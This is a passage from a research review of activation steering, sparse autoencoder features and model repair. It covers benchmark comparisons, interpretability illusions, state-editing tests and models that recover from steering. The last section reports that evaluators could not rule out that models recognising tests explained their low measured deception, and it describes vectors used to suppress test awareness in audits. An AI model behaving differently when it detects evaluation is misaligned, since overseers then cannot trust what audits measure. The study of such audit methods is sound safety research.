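The comparison puts SAE features at a disadvantage because each concept came from a feature's automatic label. If the label was wrong, steering with that feature would fail, but the difference of means could still succeed because it used examples written to fit the label. The task also differs from repair because it adds a concept to an unrelated answer and does not measure whether nearby behaviour stays the same. Goyal and Daumé also note this limitation.

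Better labels improve the features' steering scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching their activity to the tags users gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features' scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA fine-tuning, though prompting still did better.

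They describe this as a partial rebuttal. It shows that AxBench underestimated SAE features, but not that features beat a difference of means, since nobody computed difference-of-means vectors for the new labels. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones, probably because their labels were simpler. The new method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for finished products.

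Other researchers have improved the scores by selecting features according to their effects on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected them with a measure based on the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores on three models, with the smallest relative gain on the largest one. *From Input to Output* (2026) selected features of Gemma 2 2B using descriptions of both the texts that activate them and the changes they cause. This raised the steering score by 23.2% over using every feature, averaged over different degrees of selection, and by 30.5% over an earlier filter, so the earlier filter did slightly worse than no filter.

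The starting score was only 0.140 out of 2, so most features steer poorly even with the better selection. Filtering also raises the average by discarding concepts that no feature steers well, which doesn't help a developer who needs to repair one of those concepts. The case for using SAE features in repair is therefore strongest when a suitable feature happens to exist, as with the toxic persona feature in emergent misalignment.

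### Vectors that work through an unused route

Even a reliable vector may not act through the mechanism that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave a precise account of how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. They studied activation patching restricted to one direction u, which takes only the component along u from the other run:

x → x + ((x′ − x)·u)u

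Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first encodes politeness but doesn't affect later components. The second is always zero in ordinary text, but changing it would strongly affect later components. The third encodes politeness and is the one the model uses. The politeness of the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third.

| Activation | Value | Politeness of the output |
|---|---|---|
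| Blunt text | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Polite text | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Blunt text with the polite first coordinate | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Blunt text with the polite second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Blunt text patched along u = (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last edit has the same effect as changing politeness itself, although it does not change the third coordinate. The unread coordinate supplies the information about politeness, and u carries it to the dormant coordinate, which then changes the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model stores politeness in u.

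Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models, including in factual recall. They argued that this helps explain why fact edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact, a puzzle Hase and colleagues had raised. They did not reject patching altogether, and showed a case where earlier circuit analysis supported the direction it had found.

In a 2024 reply, several of the AxBench researchers argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree about how common the problem is, but the arithmetic in the example is correct either way.

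The example matters most for repair when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output, because such a search could easily find the dormant coordinate. The difference of means between polite and blunt texts is (2,0,2), where the dormant coordinate is zero because it never varies in ordinary text. This is a reason to prefer a difference of means for diagnosis, even where an optimised vector, such as the refusal vectors of Wollschläger and colleagues, repairs the behaviour better.

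### Changing the state or only the answer

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) directly tested whether an edit changes something the model goes on to use. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of the current bit without changing the written token.

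A simplified version shows why this is a good test. Suppose the bit is 0 and an edit is meant to change it to 1.

| Next move | Without the edit | If the edit changes the state | If the edit only favours the answer "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the flip distinguishes the last two columns. A single successful answer after "keep" would fit either explanation.

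The edit used differences of means between states with opposite bits and was confined to 16 dimensions. Under two sets of rules, the model's next bit followed the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for 16-dimensional edits made elsewhere. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. An edit based on averages can therefore change the state a model computes from, at least when the model has been trained to record that state.

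The edit needed only one or two dimensions to reach its full effect under both sets of rules, but the circuits behind these results were quite different. Cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect under one set of rules, while cutting any single component removed at most 24% under the other. Being able to edit a behaviour along one or two dimensions is therefore not evidence that its circuit is simple.

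Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the state task, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, not far below the direct edit's rate. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the state, so it did not write directly to the state they had found.

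The tests also included two ordinary language tasks, converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. The prompts contained ten examples with shuffled answers, and each edit had to restore the correct behaviour. The reference in the table is the gain from inserting the activations of a correct prompt at the last token, from the chosen layer onwards.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
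|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The function vector worked only when it was far larger than the typical difference between the activations of a correct and a shuffled prompt, 77 times larger in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little or no positive effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three other structured vectors, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended one, so the intended vector is poor evidence of how Qwen performs the task, even though it changes the answer.

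The single-layer replacement may have failed simply because the shuffled examples remain in the prompt. Later layers can still attend to them, so even a perfect copy of the task state at one layer might not survive. Shih and colleagues accept that the state may be spread across other positions or layers. They tested only one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so the results do not show how often vectors behave this way.

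A difference-of-means vector applied at a strength of 1 shifts activations by the average difference between the two sets of prompts used to compute it. A repair that works near that strength at least keeps activations within a normal range along that direction, but one that needs a strength of 20 or more may work through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never use. Developers could check other repairs for this by reporting strengths in these units, which would take very little extra work.

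### Models that recover from steering

Large models sometimes undo the effect of a steering vector while they are writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to explain everyday subjects such as probability, while steering them with SAE features for unrelated topics. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly relevant answer, even though the steering was still active.

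Llama 3.3 70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of its steered responses, compared with under 1% for each of the four smaller models. It never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering. Vectors computed from contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features. Instructing the model to get back on track when it drifted off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

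The model may have been reacting only to its own strange text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But after a correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than recent relevant text alone could explain. They found 26 features that seem to contribute to recovery. Setting these features to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

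The study can't show that size causes the recovery, because the models also differ in design and training. The researchers steered the largest model about 41% of the way through its layers and three of the smaller ones at about 60%, so the largest had more layers left to recover in. They also deliberately chose features that were irrelevant to the question, whereas a vector that makes a model slightly more honest would give it less evidence that something had gone wrong.

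*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal post, reports a related problem in Gemma 3 models. The author asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering towards "owl". Smaller models gave the false answer, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The vector came from a single pair of sentences, and the author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, so the result may be weak evidence about traits or refusal. Readers also objected that better methods, such as steering more layers, might still work.

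Recovery would matter most in pre-release audits, such as the one in which Anthropic subtracted a test-awareness vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same post explains why developers need such methods. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, struggled to interpret its tests of Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised many of them as tests. In February 2026, Apollo could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Opus 4.6.

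An audit can tolerate more damage than a permanent repair because nobody deploys the steered model, but its result can still be wrong. If the vector has too little effect, the model may still behave well only because it recognises the test. If the vector also weakens refusal or moral judgement, as some did in *SteeringSafety*, the audit may find misbehaviour that the vector caused. Random vectors of the same length help control for this second problem, but Qwen's response to the function vectors shows that they are not enough. An auditor should also test whether vectors for unrelated concepts produce the same misbehaviour.
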